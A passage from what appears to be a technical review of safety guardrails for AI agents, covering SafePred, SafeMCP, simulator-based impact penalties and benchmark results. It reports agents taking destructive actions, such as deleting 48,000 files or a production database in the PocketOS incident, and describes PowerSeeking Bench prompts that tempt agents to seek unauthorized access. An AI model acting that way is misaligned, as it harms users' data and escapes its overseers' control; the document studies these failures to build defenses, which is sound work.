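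The evidence on delayed harm is also thin. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code. GPT-4o followed the rules in 41 of them with no guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 with a general safety prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35%, but that is its rate on all 100 OS-Harm tasks. With SafePred, the agent completed 24 of the other 56 tasks, which leaves 11 of the 44, or 25%. It completed 10 of the 44 with no guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations rather than delayed harms.

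SafePred's success depended on the simulator. With the four weakest simulators tested, the agent followed the rules in 92–94% of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 19–24%, about the same share as with no guardrail. Chen and colleagues found that some weaker models treated reasonable exploration as high risk. SafePred's main failure was mistaking signs of an attack on the screen for ordinary warnings, particularly where the rules were vague. It also used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long.

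### SafeMCP

SafePred waits for the agent to propose an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also remove a tool before the agent asks for it. The system runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, and it treats the set of tools available in a state as the agent's power.

SafeMCP sorts states into three kinds. In a *safe* state, no available tool can lead to disaster. In a *critical* state nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one tool could cause a disaster. A state is *unsafe* if the disaster has happened or every available action leads to it. The ideal set of tools in state $s_t$ is

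$$\Phi^*_t = \{a \in \mathcal{A} \mid P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s_t, a) = 0\}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains all the tools and $s'$ is the next state. The agent keeps only the tools that have no chance of producing an unsafe state. In practice, a trained model has to estimate this set:

1. The agent asks which tools are available, and the server leaves out any that SafeMCP has marked as dangerous in the current state.
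2. The agent calls one of the remaining tools.
3. Before the call runs, SafeMCP predicts the next state, classifies it, and lists the tools that would be dangerous there.
4. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call and returns an error. Otherwise the call runs, and the server hides the listed tools at the next step.

In one example, a user asks an agent to create a cryptocurrency account, transfer money to it and email the private key to someone. SafeMCP predicts that the first step will produce a private key. It lets the agent create the account but removes the email tool, so the agent can't send the key.

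SafeMCP uses a small model with 8 billion parameters. The model was first trained to predict the results of tool calls and identify unsafe later steps, and then trained on 2,000 worked examples. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded it for classifying states correctly and listing the right tools. Its reward fell if it hid a harmless tool or missed a dangerous one.

Wang and colleagues tested it on ToolEmu and on their own PowerSeeking Bench, which has 112 prompts designed to tempt an agent into seeking more access than it should have. In one, a user demands an urgent security update but lacks permission to change the files, and the agent's instructions describe security boundaries as soft targets. The scores below run from 0 to 1. On PowerSeeking Bench, utility means that the agent follows an acceptable procedure, such as asking a person for authorization.

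| Test | Agent | Safety without → with SafeMCP | Utility without → with SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSeeking Bench | GPT-4o mini | 0.37 → 0.92 | 0.17 → 0.35 |
| PowerSeeking Bench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| ToolEmu | GPT-4o | 0.42 → 0.99 | 0.25 → 0.22 |
| ToolEmu | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.54 → 0.42 |

Safety rose sharply in all four cases. Utility also rose on PowerSeeking Bench but fell on ToolEmu. On AgentHarm, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, SafeMCP reduced GPT-4o's score for carrying out harmful requests from 0.51 to 0.17, while the model's score on harmless ones fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. Several other guardrails stopped nearly all the harmful requests but lowered the score on harmless ones much more.

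Training SafeMCP to predict the environment seems to have helped. Without that stage of training, its safety score on ToolEmu with GPT-4o mini fell from 0.98 to 0.80, and its utility fell from 0.15 to 0.12. But that stage also taught the model to recognize unsafe steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

SafeMCP was trained on tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, though not on the test instructions. On Agent-SafetyBench, which wasn't used in training, it raised the average safety score from 31.2% to 77.6%. Wang and colleagues report no utility score for that test, so we can't tell how much useful work it blocked. The total cost of running the ToolEmu tasks fell from \$2.42 to \$1.50 because the agent made 382 calls instead of 584. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stopping dangerous plans early.

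The failure analysis of SafeMCP includes a case where its prediction was wrong. A user asks the agent to email a door's access log to the property manager, Jason, and the agent searches the guest list for that name. SafeMCP predicts that the search will return two clearly distinct people, classifies the next state as safe and hides no tools. But the search returns several similar entries with ambiguous addresses. By the time the agent tries to email the log to one of these addresses, SafeMCP has seen the real results, and it blocks the message.

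The second check worked because the search did no harm. If the wrongly predicted action had been a deletion, the real result would have arrived too late to prevent the damage.

AUP also discourages gains in power, but SafeMCP measures power more coarsely. A terminal is a single tool that can run almost any command, so hiding it would prevent both `git clean -fdx` and `git stash -u`. The check on individual calls could still distinguish the two commands, but only if the simulator predicted what each would do and treated the loss of files as unsafe.

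### Does the prediction make the difference?

A guardrail can improve safety without making good predictions, for example by making the agent slow down or give up. Zhao and colleagues tested for this possibility in November 2026 by varying how an agent used predictions and then tampering with the predictions. They used HarnessAudit (office work) and IS-Bench (household tasks), the same benchmarks as in their test of risks several steps ahead.

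In one setting, the agent had no simulator. In another, it could consult one but didn't have to follow its answer. In the third, every eligible action had to pass a check modeled on SafePred's, and the agent had to revise any action the check blocked. The same model usually served as both agent and simulator.

Giving agents the option to consult the simulator made little difference to safety. Safety scores in office work changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points, depending on the model. Agents consulted the simulator in 25–47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. In office work, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%.

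The mandatory check had a larger effect. Each cell shows the score without a simulator and then with the check, out of 100:

| Model | Office work: safety | Office work: completion | Household tasks: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
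| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

In office work, all four models became safer, but two lost several points of task completion. In household tasks, Gemini became considerably safer, GLM became less safe, and the other two changed little. Excluding tasks with an unclear safety result turns GPT-5.6 Terra's small decline into a small gain. The check multiplied average tokens per task by 6.3 in office work and 3.2 in household tasks.

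Zhao and colleagues then changed what the check told the agent. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in office work:

| What the agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| The same verdict with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The opposite prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| The real outcome, from a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

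The agent's safety score was highest when the guardrail's predictions were reversed. With Gemini, reversed predictions gave a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. Most actions in these tasks are harmless, so reversing the predictions probably blocked most of the agent's work and left it few chances to break rules. A safety score alone therefore can't show whether a guardrail's predictions are correct.

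The result with unrelated explanations is weaker evidence against prediction, because the check still had the simulator's original verdict and could block the same actions as before. The agent lost the explanation of how to fix those actions, which may be why it completed fewer tasks.

The last row gives the best evidence on whether better simulators would solve the problem. Here the check ran each action on a copy of the environment and judged the real result. Qwen was no safer than with ordinary predictions, and GLM's safety score hardly changed. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion improved slightly. More accurate predictions would evidently help some agents, but for others, correct information about one action at a time wasn't enough to prevent violations over the whole task.

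The transcripts suggest some reasons. One agent consulted the simulator before submitting a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The simulator predicted zero risk, the agent took this as approval, and the evaluator later recorded a breach of an access rule. In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked this and suggested switching off the strip, which was impossible in that environment. When the agent proposed pouring again, the simulator's output mentioned that the strip was still live but put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

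### Agents with a perfect simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine vision-language models on two puzzle games, navigation and robot control. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try any action there and see what would happen, with no prediction errors. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and an agent could find this out by simulating that one move.

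When agents could use the simulator, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks and improved most clearly on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

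Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Several models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and having access to it made almost no difference to their accuracy.

Some agents repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. Others misread the simulated results, or used the simulator to confirm their first guess without comparing alternatives. Agents that consulted the simulator more often tended to fail more, but that doesn't prove that consulting it caused the failures, because agents are likely to consult it more on difficult tasks.

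Success fell further when the instructions required agents to simulate before acting. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it dropped from 40% without a simulator to 24%. The test's step limit may explain part of this drop. Agents had at most 15 steps, and each simulation used one. Requiring simulation raised the average number of steps from about 7–10 to 11–14, so some agents may have run out. An agent whose simulations don't count against a limit might do better.

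The models are old by December 2026 standards, and the tests measured task success, not safety. Still, the study shows that an agent can fail to benefit from perfect one-step predictions, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found with real outcomes.

### Predicting indirect harm

With an impact penalty, a formula compares the candidate actions, so the agent doesn't decide how to use the predictions. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested a planner that also follows a fixed rule. It simulates each candidate for three steps, discards any that seem unsafe and chooses the best of those left. If none remain, it does nothing.

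The environments are artificial systems of 10 or 20 numerical variables, in which each variable's next value depends on a few others and random noise. An action sets one or two variables to new values. Harm occurs when the variable Madapathi chose, the one with the most direct and indirect causes, rises above a limit. The planner therefore has to predict effects that spread from one variable to another, like a changed setting in one service that can cause a failure in another.

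The question was whether it helps to build causal structure into the simulator. The structured model learned a separate rule for each variable and which other variables influence it. The unstructured models predicted everything together. In the table, 0 means as few violations as a planner that knows the true equations, and 1 means as many as a planner that assumes actions change nothing:

| Simulator | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one |
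|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Structured, using variables it invented itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

In the first column, the difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. A model with a separate rule for each variable can combine what it has learned about each change.

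Structure made results worse when the model had to invent its own variables. An action that set the third real variable was applied to the third invented one, though nothing in training made the two correspond. Unstructured models improved when Madapathi added a rule stating exactly which variables an action sets. One model's score fell from 0.49 to 0.38.

For a command-line agent, files, services and stored copies are natural candidates for the observed variables, which gives some support for having a simulator fill in a checklist of them. But Madapathi tested no language models, and the artificial systems had the form that the structured model assumes. Even a model given the true causal links scored 0.24 in the first column, because it still had to estimate the strength of each effect from noisy data.

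The paper also withdraws a much stronger claim. An earlier version reported a safety violation rate of 0.5% for the structured model and 18% for a Transformer, a 36-fold difference. Madapathi found that the structured model had learned no causal links in any run. It did well because the actions in that test directly set the dangerous variable, so it didn't have to predict indirect effects. The dangerous values were also larger than any in the training data, and the Transformer handled those badly. When Madapathi repeated the test with values inside the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

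The same mistake would be easy to make with terminal commands. If every harmful command in a test names the file it deletes, a simulator can pass by relying on those names and still fail on `git clean -fdx`, which deletes files without naming them.

### What carries over to impact penalties?

Qian and colleagues' findings apply only partly to the procedure described earlier. In that procedure, software runs the simulations and calculates the scores, so the agent can't skip the simulator or take a prediction as reassurance. But the agent still proposes the candidate actions, and if it doesn't propose `git stash -u`, the penalty can only make it choose a worse command or do nothing.

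Impact penalties can also make an agent appear safe by blocking its work. If the simulator exaggerates the harm of every command, the agent will stop working and cause no damage. A test of these penalties therefore has to report completed tasks as well as side effects.

Reversed predictions would have a very different effect, however. A check with a fixed limit looks at each action separately, while a penalty also ranks the candidates. Suppose the simulator in the repository example reversed each command's penalty by subtracting it from 1:

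| Command | Task score | True penalty | Reversed penalty | Final score with reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git clean -fdx` | 1.0 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| `git clean -fd` | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| `git stash -u` | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent would run the most destructive command. A bad simulator can make a blocking check look safe, but with a penalty, it can lead the agent to choose harmful actions. Accuracy therefore matters more for a penalty than the results with reversed predictions might suggest.

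Estimating an agent's impact would also take extra computation, probably more than the checks in these tests. The mandatory check in office work multiplied token use by 6.3 with only one prediction per proposed action. A penalty based on simulated attempts could need hundreds of simulator calls to choose one command. Asking a model directly what an agent could still achieve after an action would take far fewer calls, but none of these experiments tested how well a model can judge that.

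## What can reduce the bias in simulated penalties?

The errors in a simulated penalty have different causes, so they need different remedies. Averaging more samples reduces random noise, for example, but it doesn't help if the simulator invents the same backup every time. No published experiment appears to have measured how any remedy changes a simulated impact penalty, but researchers have tested some of them for other purposes:

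| Error | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missing damage to things the simulator doesn't know about | Inspect the machine first and mark what is still unknown | Similar information helped agents in text games |
| Random differences between the two branches | Simulate both from the same assumptions and average several pairs | Mixed results in a board game |
| Overlooking rare disasters | Penalize the worst outcomes instead of the average | Follows from the analysis only |
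| Choosing an action because the simulator underestimates its harm | Estimate the chosen action again with fresh samples | Follows from the analysis only |
| Trusting a poorly founded prediction | Ignore the simulator when uncertainty is high | Tested in a simulated shop and household tasks |
| Not knowing how a tool behaves | Fine-tune the simulator or show it records of similar actions | Improved task success in most settings tested |

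### Looking before simulating

The easiest remedy for omissions is *anchoring*, which means giving the simulator real observations to start from. In the simulated shop, providing real search results at the start removed most of one agent's losses on replay.

Before an agent simulates `git clean -fdx`, it can run `git status --ignored`. In the repository example, this command lists `notes.txt` as untracked, and `.env` and the dependencies folder as ignored. The simulator then doesn't have to guess what `git clean` would delete.

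The right query depends on the candidate action. On Windows, `dir /AL` shows which entries in a folder are links or junctions, so it could have warned the agent that deleted 48,000 files. `git ls-files notes.txt` prints nothing if Git isn't tracking the notes, in which case `git restore` can't bring them back. The agent should read no more than it needs. For example, the name `.env` is enough to estimate the penalty, and printing the file would copy its passwords into the agent's history.

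Some facts aren't on the machine. A list of Railway's storage volumes wouldn't show whether the company keeps deleted ones for 48 hours, so the agent would have to check the documentation.

### Marking what is still unknown

The simulator should return "unknown" for anything the agent hasn't inspected, and the penalty calculation should account for that uncertainty. In the earlier example of the unopened `measurements` folder, the penalty for deleting it is 0.8 if the readings are there and zero if they aren't. If the software treats "unknown" as "unchanged", the penalty is always zero. If there is a 50% chance that the readings are there, the expected penalty is 0.4. Because the best and worst cases differ so much, the agent has good reason to run `ls measurements` before deciding.

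The worst case should apply only to things the command could affect. Otherwise every unopened file would raise the penalty of every command, and the agent would do nothing.

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from knowing what is uncertain. Their agents played text games and could ask where an object was. When agents hadn't seen the object, they did consistently better if the answer listed every place it could still be than if they were told only that they hadn't observed it yet. When some places were more likely than others, adding the probabilities helped agents finish sooner.

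In one task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used up all its steps searching the fridge, cabinets and drawers for an egg. When it had the list of possible places, it eventually looked in the garbage can and found the egg.

This suggests that a simulator should list what an unopened folder might contain, with probabilities, instead of answering "unknown". But Kumar and colleagues wrote the rules for these lists by hand, using exact knowledge of where things can be in each game. A simulator would have to estimate the possibilities itself.

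The model might also be too sure of its checklist entries. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence makes agents commit to answers that nobody could know. An invented file listing is evidence of this kind. Letting ordinary software decide what counts as known would therefore be safer. Each entry could point to the tool output that supports it, and the software would change any unsupported entry to "unknown".

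A simulator can also use facts from earlier tasks. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, by Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, the agent extracts facts after each attempt, checks that they are consistent with what happened, and gives them to the simulator next time. The system keeps facts that are critical to the task, but to estimate a penalty it would also have to keep facts about what can't be undone.

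### Simulating both branches together

When an agent simulates an action and the no-op separately, random differences between the two can look like impact. A standard way to reduce this noise is to use the same random draws on both sides of a comparison, a technique that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces back to work on common random numbers in the 1990s. It works because

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_\varnothing - \hat V_a) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_\varnothing) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_a) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_\varnothing, \hat V_a)$$

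where Var is the variance of an estimate and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. The more their errors move together, the less noise remains in the difference.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing two language models took up to 75% fewer samples when both used the same random seed. The reduction may be smaller when estimating a penalty, because the texts of the two branches soon diverge and the same seed may then lead to unrelated choices.

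Sharing assumptions between the two branches probably matters more than sharing a seed. The agent could sample a *scenario* that specifies the unknown facts, such as whether a backup exists, and use it in both. It should sample a new scenario for each pair of branches, because if it wrongly assumed a backup every time, the penalty would still be too low, as in the earlier example.

The closest test of shared assumptions comes from Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and the game carries them all out at once. The researchers changed one player's orders and had language models predict the next board with the old orders and with the new ones. The table shows how often the models predicted a difference when there was none:

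| Simulator | Other players' orders hidden | Other players' orders given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 40.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 45.9% | 89.7% |

Fixing the other players' orders in both branches roughly halved the false differences for the larger fine-tuned model, but doubled them for GPT-6 Sol. Part of the reason is that the prompted models didn't give repeatable answers. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimize randomness, GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer every time for only 3 of 17 groups of repeated prompts, while the fine-tuned models did so for all 17.

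An agent can avoid this problem by having the simulator predict the no-op state once and then list what the action would change. Software applies the list to that state, so everything else stays identical in both branches. But a change missing from the list adds nothing to the penalty, so this method also needs the read-only queries and marked unknowns.

For each goal, the agent should also average the signed differences over several pairs before taking the absolute value. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.1$, noise gave a harmless command an average penalty of 0.113. If the errors in the two branches have a correlation of 0.75, averaging four pairs this way reduces the penalty to 0.028. Taking the absolute value of each difference before averaging gives 0.056, however many pairs the agent uses.

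### Giving rare disasters more weight

If a command has a 2% chance of destroying everything and otherwise does no harm, its average loss is only 0.02 on a scale where 1 is total destruction. The agent could instead base the penalty on a high quantile, such as the 99% quantile, which is the smallest loss that at least 99% of outcomes don't exceed. For this command, that loss is 1, so it gets the same penalty as a command that is certain to destroy everything.

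The penalty can depend heavily on which quantile is used. The 95% quantile is 0 because 98% of the outcomes are harmless, so the 2% that are disasters don't affect it. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes avoids this sharp cutoff. That group contains all the disasters and another 3% of outcomes that are harmless, so the penalty is 0.4.

Using a quantile changes how much weight a sampled disaster gets, but ten samples will still miss this disaster 82% of the time. High quantiles also exaggerate noise. With independent errors of $\sigma = 0.1$ in each branch, the 95% quantile of the apparent loss from a harmless command is 0.23. The agent should therefore reduce the noise first, then take the quantile over scenarios.

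Another approach is to search for disasters deliberately. *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* describes StressDream, which steers a robot's video simulator towards plausible but critical outcomes. A command-line agent could prompt its simulator for a hidden fact that would explain why a command had caused serious damage. For a deletion on Windows, the simulator might suggest that a folder is really a junction, which the agent can then check. The agent shouldn't average these outcomes with ordinary samples, because searching for disasters doesn't show how likely they are.

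### Estimating the chosen action again

When an agent chooses the action with the lowest of several noisy penalty estimates, that estimate is usually too low. Estimating the chosen action's penalty again from fresh samples removes this bias, because the agent didn't use those samples to make the choice.

In the earlier example, a candidate with a true penalty of 0.5 gets past a limit of 0.3 about 9% of the time, and with ten such candidates, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets past. If the agent also requires a fresh estimate below 0.3, each candidate passes only 0.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes falls to 8%. The agent must not keep drawing new estimates until one passes, since that would bring the bias back.

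Drawing more samples from the simulator helps only with random errors. If it predicts the effect of `git clean` incorrectly, it will probably make the same mistake again. A second simulator might help, but two language models can make the same mistake, so a read-only query is the better check where one exists.

The results from Diplomacy also suggest that missing information can matter more than a lack of samples. Ni and colleagues had an agent simulate several sets of orders and play the best one. When the simulator had to guess the other players' orders, simulating more sets raised the predicted gain but not the real one. Simulating more sets led to real gains only when the simulator knew those orders.

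The pattern was similar for whole plans. When the fine-tuned 1.7B model had to predict the other players' orders, the agent succeeded in 82.8% of simulated games, but its orders worked in only 41.2% of replays in the real game. When the model was given the other players' orders, the agent succeeded in 55.8% of simulated games, and its orders worked in 50.8% of replays.

### What DreamPhase does with uncertainty

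Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis (2026), in *DreamPhase*, built an agent that takes uncertainty into account when it plans. A small learned model simulates several possible futures. The system scores them, filters them through a safety gate, and turns the best one into a short note in the agent's prompt. According to a summary of the paper, Paper Notes' *DreamPhase*, the score of a future is

$$\tilde G = G - \beta u$$

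where $G$ is its estimated value, $u$ is the uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. If $u$ is above a threshold for the best future, the agent ignores the simulation and decides from its real history.

In the simulated shop, the agent averaged fewer than 10 real calls per attempt, compared with about 40 for an earlier search method. It also took about 5 times fewer irreversible actions in the shop and 4.9 times fewer in ALFWorld. Much of the improvement in the shop probably came from making fewer calls, since irreversible actions per call fell by only about 20%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty term.

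An impact penalty would need two changes to this design. Paper Notes describes $u$ as a measure of how much the agent's choice of action varies when parts of its network are randomly switched off. An agent can consistently choose to run `git clean -fd` even when the simulator has no information about whether the notes are backed up. The penalty should instead rise with uncertainty about what would be lost.

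The fallback for a distrusted simulation would also have to change, because DreamPhase's agent still acts in that case. An agent considering a deletion should instead inspect the machine, ask the user or do nothing.

Developers also have to choose the threshold. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set one for robots. This statistical method calculates the threshold from examples with known outcomes. The threshold is reliable only if new cases resemble those examples.

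Low uncertainty can be misleading in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of simulator on four simulated control tasks, measuring uncertainty by how much the outputs of five predictors differed. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar situation, it could drift back towards familiar ones, where the predictions became similar again even though the simulation no longer matched reality. A language model might similarly simulate a routine restoration from backup after an unusual data loss. An agent should therefore keep the highest uncertainty from any step of a rollout, not just the last.

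### Fine-tuning or retrieval?

A simulator can use records of past actions to learn how an environment behaves, through either fine-tuning or retrieval, which adds similar records to the prompt. *How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using four language models in five environments: ALFWorld, TextWorld, WebShop, simulated negotiations and a word game about deception. In each of the 20 settings, an agent proposed five actions, the simulator predicted the result of each, and the agent took the one with the best predicted result.

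Fine-tuning gave better results than retrieval in 15 of the 20 settings. In 9 settings, though, at least one of the two methods did worse than a simple alternative, such as an ordinary prompt or no simulator. Retrieval needed less data. In two environments it nearly reached its best performance with 40 recorded steps, while fine-tuning produced almost no reward until it had about 80.

A hybrid method, fine-tuned to use retrieved records, performed best in 17 settings. It achieved 77% of the reward an agent could get with a perfect simulator, compared with 60% for the next best method.

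Retrieval often missed the most useful records. Even among the 20 most similar records, the most helpful one ranked in the top five at most about 70% of the time. Searching first for similar situations, and then for similar actions among those, usually worked better. In TextWorld, this nearly doubled the reward, from 6.50 to 12.62. This two-step search should also suit `git restore notes.txt`, because searching by command alone would mostly return successes.

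The choice of records also matters. Fine-tuning and retrieval both did worst when the records came only from agents pursuing their tasks or only from agents exploring. Fine-tuning did best when 75% of the records came from exploration, and retrieval did best at 50%. To simulate penalties, the exploration should include destructive commands and attempts to recover from them, run on disposable machines.

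Ashok and colleagues measured task reward and didn't test a terminal, so their results don't show which method would predict side effects better. For a new system with few records, it seems sensible to start with retrieval.

### Checking the penalty on disposable machines

Developers need to check whether their remedies have improved the penalties. They can use the test on disposable machines described earlier, which compares simulated penalties with penalties from real runs for each type of command. Each task should offer several candidate commands so that developers can also check whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

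The comparison of simulated and real penalties should cover the sign and size of the errors and the ranking of candidates. The average of simulated minus real penalties shows whether the simulator tends to underestimate or overestimate harm. The average absolute error shows how large the mistakes are, including those that cancel out in the first average. To check the ranking, testers can count how often the simulator puts two candidates for the same task in the right order, and measure how much extra harm the agent causes by relying on that ranking.

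Programs should judge the results where possible, such as by checking that a recovered file is identical to the original. If a language model has to judge, it shouldn't be the simulator. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a model's evaluation is worth less if the model isn't sufficiently independent of the system it judges.

Shuffling the simulated penalties tests whether the predictions matter. The testers give each command the penalty simulated for another command of the same type from a different task. In the experiment with reversed predictions, the agent looked safe, probably because the check blocked most of its work. Shuffling keeps the same mix of high and low penalties, so it changes the overall level of caution much less than reversing does. If the agent causes no more harm with shuffled penalties than with the original ones, the simulator's predictions about individual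 commands aren't making it safer.

A short test without failures proves little. If the simulator misses a share $p$ of destructive effects, the chance that it misses none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the *rule of three*:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 30 destructive commands finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 destructive commands with no misses. Harmless commands don't count towards the total, and 30 variations on `git clean` aren't 30 independent trials. The limit applies only to the kinds of commands and machines in the test.

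### When is a dry run or a copy better?

Some tools offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -ndx` lists everything that `git clean -fdx` would delete. When a reliable dry run is available, it is usually the best choice. It applies the tool's own rules to the real files, so the agent doesn't need a language model to predict the deletions. But the list doesn't show whether anyone could recover the files, so the agent still has to judge that. Many tools have no dry run, and a dry run may leave out the effects of other programs that the command would start.

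Running the command in a copy of the machine is better for scripts and other commands whose effects are hard to predict. It suits projects that are small, easy to copy and independent of other systems. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues for simulation because simulator queries use fewer resources than real trials. That argument is weak for a small project folder, where copying the folder and running the command may take seconds, while a penalty based on simulated attempts could take 604 simulator calls.

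A copy of the agent's machine doesn't include the outside services the agent uses. If someone had copied the machine in the PocketOS incident, the access token in the copy would still have worked, and a trial run of `volumeDelete` would have deleted the real production database. Blocking the copy's internet access would prevent that, but the command would then fail, so the trial run wouldn't show the effects of the deletion. To reproduce the service, the agent would need the provider's software, data and retention rules. Some providers offer a test version, though it may not keep deleted data for as long as the real one.

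A simulator is most useful for services like this. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* recommends simulation for web agents because many actions on real websites are irreversible. The simulator should have the provider's current documentation and should answer "unknown" if the documentation doesn't make clear whether a deletion is permanent.
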